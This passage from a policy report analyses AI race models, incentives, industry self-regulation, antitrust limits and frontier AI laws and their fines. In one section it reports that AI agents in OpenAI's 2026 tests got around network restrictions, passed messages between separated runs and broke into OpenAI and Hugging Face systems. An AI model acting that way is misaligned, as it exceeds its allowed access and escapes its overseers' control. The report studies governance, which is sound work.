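The length of the race also affects which penalties work. Han and colleagues tested a regulator that sometimes catches a careless developer and takes away its revenue for that round. In a short race this made almost no difference, even when the developer also lost its revenue in later rounds, because the prize was worth so much more than the revenue. A fine based on current sales could fail for the same reason if a developer expects to dominate a much larger market later. In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers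 base their choices on ordinary revenue, and detection becomes important. Careful strategies then do well, sometimes even where the developers would earn more by taking risks.

### Slowing careless rivals or speeding up careful ones

The incentives in the 2020 paper act on speed instead of money. A careful developer can give up some of its own speed to slow a rival that has just played UNSAFE, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can do the same to help a careful rival, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff.

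Penalties can work in this model even when they hurt the punisher as much as the target. If *s* = 2 and a sanction slows each side by one unit, the punisher stops and the careless developer slows to half its speed. The careless developer still wins, but it takes about twice as long, and the top of the dilemma zone falls from 0.83 to about 0.75. A sanction that stops both developers eliminates the dilemma zone. Such a ruinous penalty can spread because punishers are careful themselves, so they never have to use it on one another.

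Penalties can deter too much risk-taking when they are easy to impose and very effective. Punishers then outcompete careless developers even where *p*ᵣ is below 1 − 1/*s*, and careful development spreads although taking risks would have earned the developers more on average. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could cause it by punishing all careless development without first estimating the risk.

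Rewards need to be more efficient than penalties to have any effect. For a population of helpers and careless developers, the upper boundary is 1 − (1 + *n*)/(3*s*), where *n* is the speed the careful rival gains minus the speed the helper gives up. Help therefore has no effect if the rival gains only as much speed as the helper loses. If the rival gains one unit more, the boundary falls from 0.83 to 0.67 when *s* = 2.

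Free-riding also limits how well rewards work. A careful developer that accepts help and gives none does better than one that helps others, so helpers are always rare. They still do some good, because they can displace careless developers before careful free-riders replace them. But careless developers can then displace the free-riders, and the cycle can begin again. Within the dilemma zone, penalties usually reduced carelessness at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when the helper gave up a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more, for example when giving up 1.5 units of speed provided 3.

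Rewards had one clear advantage in that they never suppressed risk-taking below the lower boundary. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risks are unknown, and that strong penalties suit technologies already known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. That advice depends heavily on whose losses the model includes.

### Pledges backed by penalties

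A regulator that can't estimate *p*ᵣ might let developers reveal what they know about it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a race in which two developers can agree beforehand to play SAFE. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then plays UNSAFE, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses may race without penalty.

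Most developers that are willing to sign an agreement will play UNSAFE against one that refuses, so the refuser can't exploit their caution. In the dilemma zone, two careless developers earn less than two careful ones, so a developer that refuses earns less than it would by signing with a partner that keeps the agreement.

The simulations used *s* = 1.5, for which the dilemma zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78. At low risk, most developers refused to sign and raced openly. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy was to sign, keep the agreement and punish anyone who broke it. At higher risks, being careful without signing became the most common strategy. Pledges reduced carelessness in much of the dilemma zone compared with penalties alone, and they avoided the over-regulation that blanket penalties caused at low risk. The pattern was similar whether the other developer or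 an institution punished violators.

Weak penalties allow developers to sign the pledge and then cheat. The pledge therefore doesn't replace the deterrence condition, since someone still has to detect cheating and impose a penalty larger than the gain. The pledge does make it possible to punish only the developers that promised to be careful. It works best if those developers know the risk better than the regulator does, which is plausible for frontier AI, and if they would suffer most of the damage themselves, which is implausible.

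### Users, regulators and the press

Later models include some of the other people who can penalize a developer. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates developers, users, and media coverage that damages the reputation of developers whose products are unsafe. Coverage could lead developers to make safe products and users to adopt them, but not when the information was unreliable, or when following the news or making products safe cost too much.

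Those failures fit the deterrence condition. Lost customers are a kind of fine, and unreliable news reduces the difference between *p*, the chance of penalising a careless company, and *q*, the chance of penalising an innocent one. Higher safety costs raise *G*.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes a model with four populations: developers, users, regulators and commentators who can investigate the other parties. It builds on an earlier finding that regulation was effective and development was safe only when users based their trust in developers on how effective regulators were. If people buy a product regardless of who oversees it, developers lose no sales when the regulator is weak. The finding is encouraging for ordinary consumer risks, but users' choices offer less protection against catastrophic risks, which fall largely on people who aren't customers.

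### Do people play the race this way?

The race model mostly includes developers that are always careful or always careless. In the short race, Han and colleagues also tested a strategy that starts carefully and then copies its rival's last move, and found that it left the boundaries unchanged. In a later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) suggests trying mixed and random strategies. He also reports that the dilemma shrinks considerably when some developers have many more connections than others and so influence more of their peers.

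An experiment with people is a reason to take changing strategies seriously. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched participants in pairs for a race of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it increased the risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

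Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not detectably change how often people chose the unsafe move. A separate measure of each person's taste for risk did not predict their choices either. People were more likely to play unsafe just after their opponent had done so, and they tended to play unsafe more when they were behind and less when they were ahead. The researchers had planned the comparison of risk levels in advance but looked for the other patterns only afterwards, so those patterns need a fresh test. Participants in a short game may also behave quite differently from a company's board.

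If the patterns hold in real companies, a regulator should care a great deal about the first visible violation, because rivals may copy it. If the penalty lets the violator keep its lead, rivals would still have the same reason to cut corners. Taking away that lead, such as by delaying the violator's release, might ease the pressure to race more than an equally costly fine would.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as the players. The models differed widely in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. Some could recall the rules but could not track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how a company would behave.

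### When a disaster harms everyone

In the basic model, a disaster harms only the careless developer that causes it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the careful rival loses some or all of its earnings too. In a short race, neither boundary moved, but that is because a careful developer facing a careless one had almost no earnings to lose.

In the model, the careful developer does not win the prize even when a disaster has eliminated its rival. If it could, the same calculation with *s* = 2 would lower the upper boundary from 0.83 to about 0.63. Careful companies would then have a reason to wait for careless ones to fail. They would have no such reason if a disaster ruined the whole market, so the original boundary fits that kind of disaster better than one that ruins only the careless company.

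A much larger change comes from counting people outside the industry. The "social welfare" in the model is the average payoff of the developers, which is why a 40 per cent chance of disaster can appear worthwhile. Suppose instead that when both developers are careless, one disaster would ruin both and also cost outsiders *k* times the prize. Being careful is then better for society when

*p*ᵣ > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *k*).

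The developers' own boundary does not move, because they still ignore what outsiders lose. For *s* = 2 the gap becomes very wide:

| Outsiders' loss | Careful development is better for society when *p*ᵣ is above | Developers still race when *p*ᵣ is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 83% |
| Equal to the prize | 25% | 83% |
| 9 times the prize | 5% | 83% |
| 99 times the prize | 0.5% | 83% |

If the prize is $1 trillion, the last row represents a loss of $99 trillion, somewhat less than the world's annual output.

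The finding that developers may race against the common interest therefore still holds, and is much stronger when outsiders' losses are large. The warning about over-regulation then applies only to very small risks. The advice to prefer rewards when the risk is unknown also becomes much weaker, because a mistaken penalty would prevent some innovation, while failing to impose a needed one could lead to many deaths. Voluntary pledges also look less effective. Developers will sign when careful development is better for them, which with *s* = 2 means a disaster risk above 50 per cent. If outsiders would lose nine times the prize, society needs developers to be careful from 5 per cent upwards, but they would decline to sign at risks between 5 and 50 per cent.

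This problem may remain even if a catastrophe would also destroy the developers, making them fear it as much as everyone else does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives one reason. A company deciding whether to move first compares the outcome if it does with the outcome if its rival does. If the catastrophe is equally bad and equally likely in both cases, it cancels out of the comparison, however large it is, leaving only the advantage of being first.

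The argument fails if one company's restraint reduces the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. The leader can therefore reduce the danger by pausing. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can sustain a cautious strategy without a regulator, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, both racing and caution are stable, and which one occurs could depend on what each company expects the other to do.

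This caution depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between development and deployment, during which the rival can't observe a new capability. A longer delay makes secret development more attractive because a company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Penalties in the race models have the same weakness, since a developer can punish an unsafe move only after noticing it. Inspections of unreleased systems could therefore support restraint even if the inspectors never imposed a fine.

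*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large a correction shared risk might require. In its model, three laboratories choose how much computing power to use to make their models more capable. Laboratories that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. A laboratory that speeds up keeps the benefit of arriving early but counts only its own third of the losses it might cause.

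Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard, meaning the accumulated risk of catastrophe, to be worth accepting. All three laboratories acting together would require a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which is the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A laboratory acting alone would require three times that, or 0.75 per cent, because it ignores the other two laboratories' losses. The chance of taking the prize from a rival adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to about 8.3 per cent, or 33 times what the group would require.

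In the main version of the model, the racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on capability research, set to maximise their joint profits, lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance to 6 per cent. If only one laboratory adopts that limit, the chance falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when they all adopt it.

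The 75 per cent figure is an assumption from a forecasting group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at a set speed. The results therefore show how the incentives interact but can't serve as forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common limit still reduces it to about 4 per cent, but the prize explains less of the gap and the laboratories' disregard for one another's losses explains more.

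Gan also used this model to test whether rewarding or requiring safety work is enough without limiting speed. Gan raised the share of computing power that every laboratory devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The laboratories responded by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power from customers, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same share for safety and a common limit on capability research, it fell to about 4 per cent. A reward that lets careful developers move faster, as in the 2020 race model, could be worse still if speed itself is dangerous. Such a reward would have to require developers to use the advantage for something other than reaching the next capability sooner.

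## Developers regulating themselves and each other

Frontier developers could set common limits without waiting for a regulator, and they know things about their systems that nobody else does. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers were best placed to notice early. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

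Developers therefore need a role in oversight, but they shouldn't be the only judges. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They write that at most laboratories an outside evaluator can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Forms of self-regulation differ mainly in how much power to check and stop a system they give to someone other than its developer.

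### A framework written by one company

In a safety framework, a developer promises to add particular safeguards if a model reaches one of the thresholds the developer has set. Such promises can change how a model is released. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stronger filters on questions about weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with such weapons.

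But each company chooses its own threshold, runs its own tests and can rewrite its own framework. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it must announce the change. A company facing competition has an obvious reason to want such a clause, but it also means that one careless developer can lead another to weaken its commitments.

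*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Part of the shortfall reflects missing science, because the criteria include numerical limits on risk. But a company that copied the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would score 52 per cent, so even the highest-scoring company could improve considerably without new science.

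Good practices can also spread without an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and the effect is probably strongest for practices that job candidates can see. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. He considers that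 a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

### Promises made together

A joint commitment makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals promise the same thing at the same time. Seven companies made eight commitments at the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

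These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would still get zero. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on a safeguard it has no evidence of. The low scores therefore still matter for a pledge meant to restrain everyone.

Sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including promises to publish frameworks and be open about how they applied them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking these commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and publishing safety details only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

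The newest joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An external auditor should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

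The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The target for the board committees is softer, since each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

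The dates are an improvement because journalists can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. They will find it harder to judge the audits, since each company hires its own auditor and the first standards are internal. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. In the race models, pledges worked only when someone could detect cheating and impose a penalty larger than the gain. The accord does not yet provide for either.

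### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Brundage thinks a body like this could help develop standards in close contact with daily practice, which a legislature would struggle to do.

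Companies find it easiest to share information that helps them all without embarrassing any of them. If criminals find a way around one company's safeguards, its rivals want to know before the same trick works on them. A company has much less reason to volunteer that its own staff ignored a warning, since customers, competitors and people suing it could use the admission against it. The Forum cannot inspect its members or punish them for keeping quiet.

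### How FINRA and INPO get their force

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, usually funded by an industry, that writes rules for its members, inspects them and disciplines those that break the rules. Two American examples that often come up in debates about AI get their power from quite different sources.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 securities brokers. It examines their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals from its decisions and can punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

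The SEC has needed that last power. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the dealers had too much influence over FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to police them. The SEC made it reform, and people from outside the industry now outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

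The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies more on its members' fear of one another's mistakes. American utilities founded it in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realised that a second accident at any plant could close all of them. No statute requires them to belong, but every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States does. A team that includes staff from other utilities visits and grades each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its reports confidential but discusses the grades with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. A poor grade can also raise the plant's premiums with the utilities' mutual insurer.

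The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the limits of peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's intervention mattered, but it came after the government had closed the plant.

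The industry's unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused.

AI developers share some of the utilities' fear, since a catastrophe at one laboratory could bring harsh restrictions on all. But most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies that lost nothing by showing a visiting engineer from another state how they ran their plants. A frontier developer would be showing its most valuable secrets to a direct competitor. An AI version of INPO would probably have to use its own inspectors, and would then lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that made INPO effective.

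The FINRA model has a different problem, which is that there are so few frontier AI developers. FINRA doesn't depend much on any single broker for its budget, and expelling one hardly affects the market. A body with five or six large AI developers as members would depend on each for a good part of its income, and expelling one could cut millions of users off from its products.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

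By July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a body like FINRA, the brokers' regulator, to vet AI models for safety with the industry's help, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wallstreetcn's summary of the report in Chinese adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft the plan, that the body would report to the SEC, and that technology leaders had complained that the government's recent steps to slow model releases were arbitrary. So part of the plan's appeal to developers was predictability. In September OpenAI announced it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they were also looking to FINRA as a model.

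In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Graham Steele (2026) draws the opposite lesson from finance. He would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role and keep public regulators in charge. FINRA's history supports his view, because the SEC dealt with the Nasdaq dealers when their own association would not.

The Constitution may require a strong public supervisor in any case. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the government may not give unsupervised power to a private body. A private AI regulator would face the same objection. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who argues that existing government systems are poorly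 suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the laboratories' safeguards. The government's lack of expertise is the reason to delegate to a private body, but the delegation is lawful only if the government can review that body's work, which takes the same expertise. The SEC knows little about training AI models and would need many new staff to review a private AI regulator properly.

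Stock exchanges, which are also SROs, could regulate developers in a more limited way by setting conditions for the companies whose shares they list. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the SEC to approve standards that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies, with public reporting (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). A developer that disliked the standards could list elsewhere, so the standards would mainly help careful companies show investors that they are careful.

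### What developers asked for in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei called for a system like aviation's, in which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo independent examination before release. Sellers explains in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* that the examiners would look at cyberattacks, biological weapons, automated research in dangerous fields and loss of human control. The government could then block a model that failed.

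Employees made a broader request on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Amodei was among them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and accepted that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance.

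By September Amodei thought that point had come, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the OpenAI breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

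In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He also notes that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay its stock market listing. Karpf is right about the penalties. An embedded evaluator could still have helped at OpenAI in May, when the problem was that nobody understood what the traffic meant. But an evaluator who understood it and met resistance could have done little except complain.

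Amodei's November essay partly answers him, because it would make the evaluators a legal requirement. Amodei lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The government could block training as well as releases. The speed limit and the power to block training would address dangers inside the company, which a check before public release misses.

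Two or three months is enough time for a serious round of tests, but how much it slows progress depends on how often a company would otherwise hand development over to a new model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks the plan falls well short. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

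Much of their disagreement stems from different estimates of how long it will take to learn to control very capable systems. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Neither has strong evidence for his estimate, and the choice between their plans depends heavily on how long the work will take.

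### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the rules impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", but that businesses making many small custom models could not. In June, the analyst Holger Mueller had similarly accused Anthropic of wanting to freeze the market and keep its place at the top. Sellers adds that Amodei's proposals closely resemble what Anthropic already does, so rivals would bear more of the cost of adapting.

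Lawmakers can respond to Sacks's objection by exempting small firms. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds, for example, keep start-ups out of its top tier. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. The more seriously a legislature takes that danger, the less it can rely on exemptions to answer Sacks.

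Amodei's other positions also count against the charge that he is seeking protection for Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him asking that states remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that companies remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obey the federal rules. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for one weak national rule and immunity from lawsuits. The proposed wait before using a new model would also delay whichever company is ahead, even if that is Anthropic.

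None of this proves that Amodei's motives are pure, but his motives matter less than the details of the rules. The risk of regulatory capture is greatest where incumbents would write the technical tests or sit on the body that applies them, as they might in a FINRA for AI. A fixed waiting period set by statute gives them less room to influence how the rule is applied.

Sacks made a different argument in September, that developers don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is true of each company acting alone, and Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and, as in Gan's model, removes only part of the shared danger. To set a common limit, the companies would have to agree with each other, and they may need the government's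 permission to do that.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses. An agreement to train smaller models or release them later looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat as harshly as price-fixing.

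A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous, and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. Frontier developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making much the same argument.

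This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. A pact between AI developers could likewise hold back safety work that one of them would otherwise have done to win customers. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses developers of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel".

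Competitors can generally share information about attacks, write voluntary technical standards and lobby together for legislation without breaking the law, so the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges and the employees' letter are both likely to be legal. The legal risk grows as an agreement comes closer to setting how fast members develop AI or what they may sell. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

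The government could give that support in several ways. Congress could exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and protects those who follow them from antitrust claims, but officials would have to find that the purpose justified the loss of competition. A legislature could also set the limit itself. Developers would then not need a private agreement that could be prosecuted, and the limit would also bind those that refused to sign one. Amodei prefers legislation for his November proposals because, in his words, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

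## Government regulators and the penalties they can impose

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of developers' earlier promises into legal requirements, and the European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. All four laws rely heavily on safety documents and incident reports that the developers write themselves. The laws differ most in the consequences of ignoring them. The maximum fine can be $1 million or hundreds of millions, and only some regulators can take a model out of use.

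### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the template for the other two states' laws. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks of models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for violating SB 53.

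New York's RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, but an amendment reduced both limits by nine-tenths, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules. Illinois's SB 315 sets the same maximums, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 is also the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

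The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
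| California SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
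| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, following California's model | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Document the model; if it poses systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
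| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations, by revenue and spending | Report incidents within 72 hours; higher tiers add a framework, audits and verification | US and participating state attorneys general; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaking an emergency order | Not law; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

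Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. But the law sets no minimum standard for what the framework must contain, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements within 180 days.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) mainly requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A developer is "large" if it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and report on the risks of their internal models. A "very large" developer, with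 more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must hire a licensed verifier as well.

Most violations would cost up to $1 million each, and each further day would count as a new violation. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day.

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary judgement that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a provisional order can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this when there is no time. A final order requires a written finding based on the facts and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

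The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order with evidence. Courts could not review that order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. An order would cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

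This is a careful design for a power that could do great damage if misused. But it gives officials only 45 days to turn a suspicion into a reasoned finding, which a testing centre with a few dozen staff might struggle to do.

### What a month's head start is worth

A fine deters a violation only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the company's gain. Suppose a developer has $24 billion in annual revenue, or $2 billion a month, and its new model would raise monthly revenue by 10 per cent. Skipping a test its framework promises would let it release the model a month early and bring in an extra $200 million, ignoring the cost of serving customers. Suppose also that the violation lasts 30 days and that any regulator that detects it imposes the maximum fine.

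| Type of fine | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fine for one violation (SB 53) | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Daily fine for 30 days (FRONTIER Act) | $30 million | None is high enough |
| Share of turnover (EU AI Act) | $720 million | Above 28 per cent |

Even if detection were certain, California would need to prove more than 200 separate violations to remove the company's gain. The daily fine removes that gain if the company breaks at least seven rules at once or leaves one violation uncorrected for more than 200 days. It is better suited to deterring a developer that refuses to hire an auditor than one that breaks a rule for a month.

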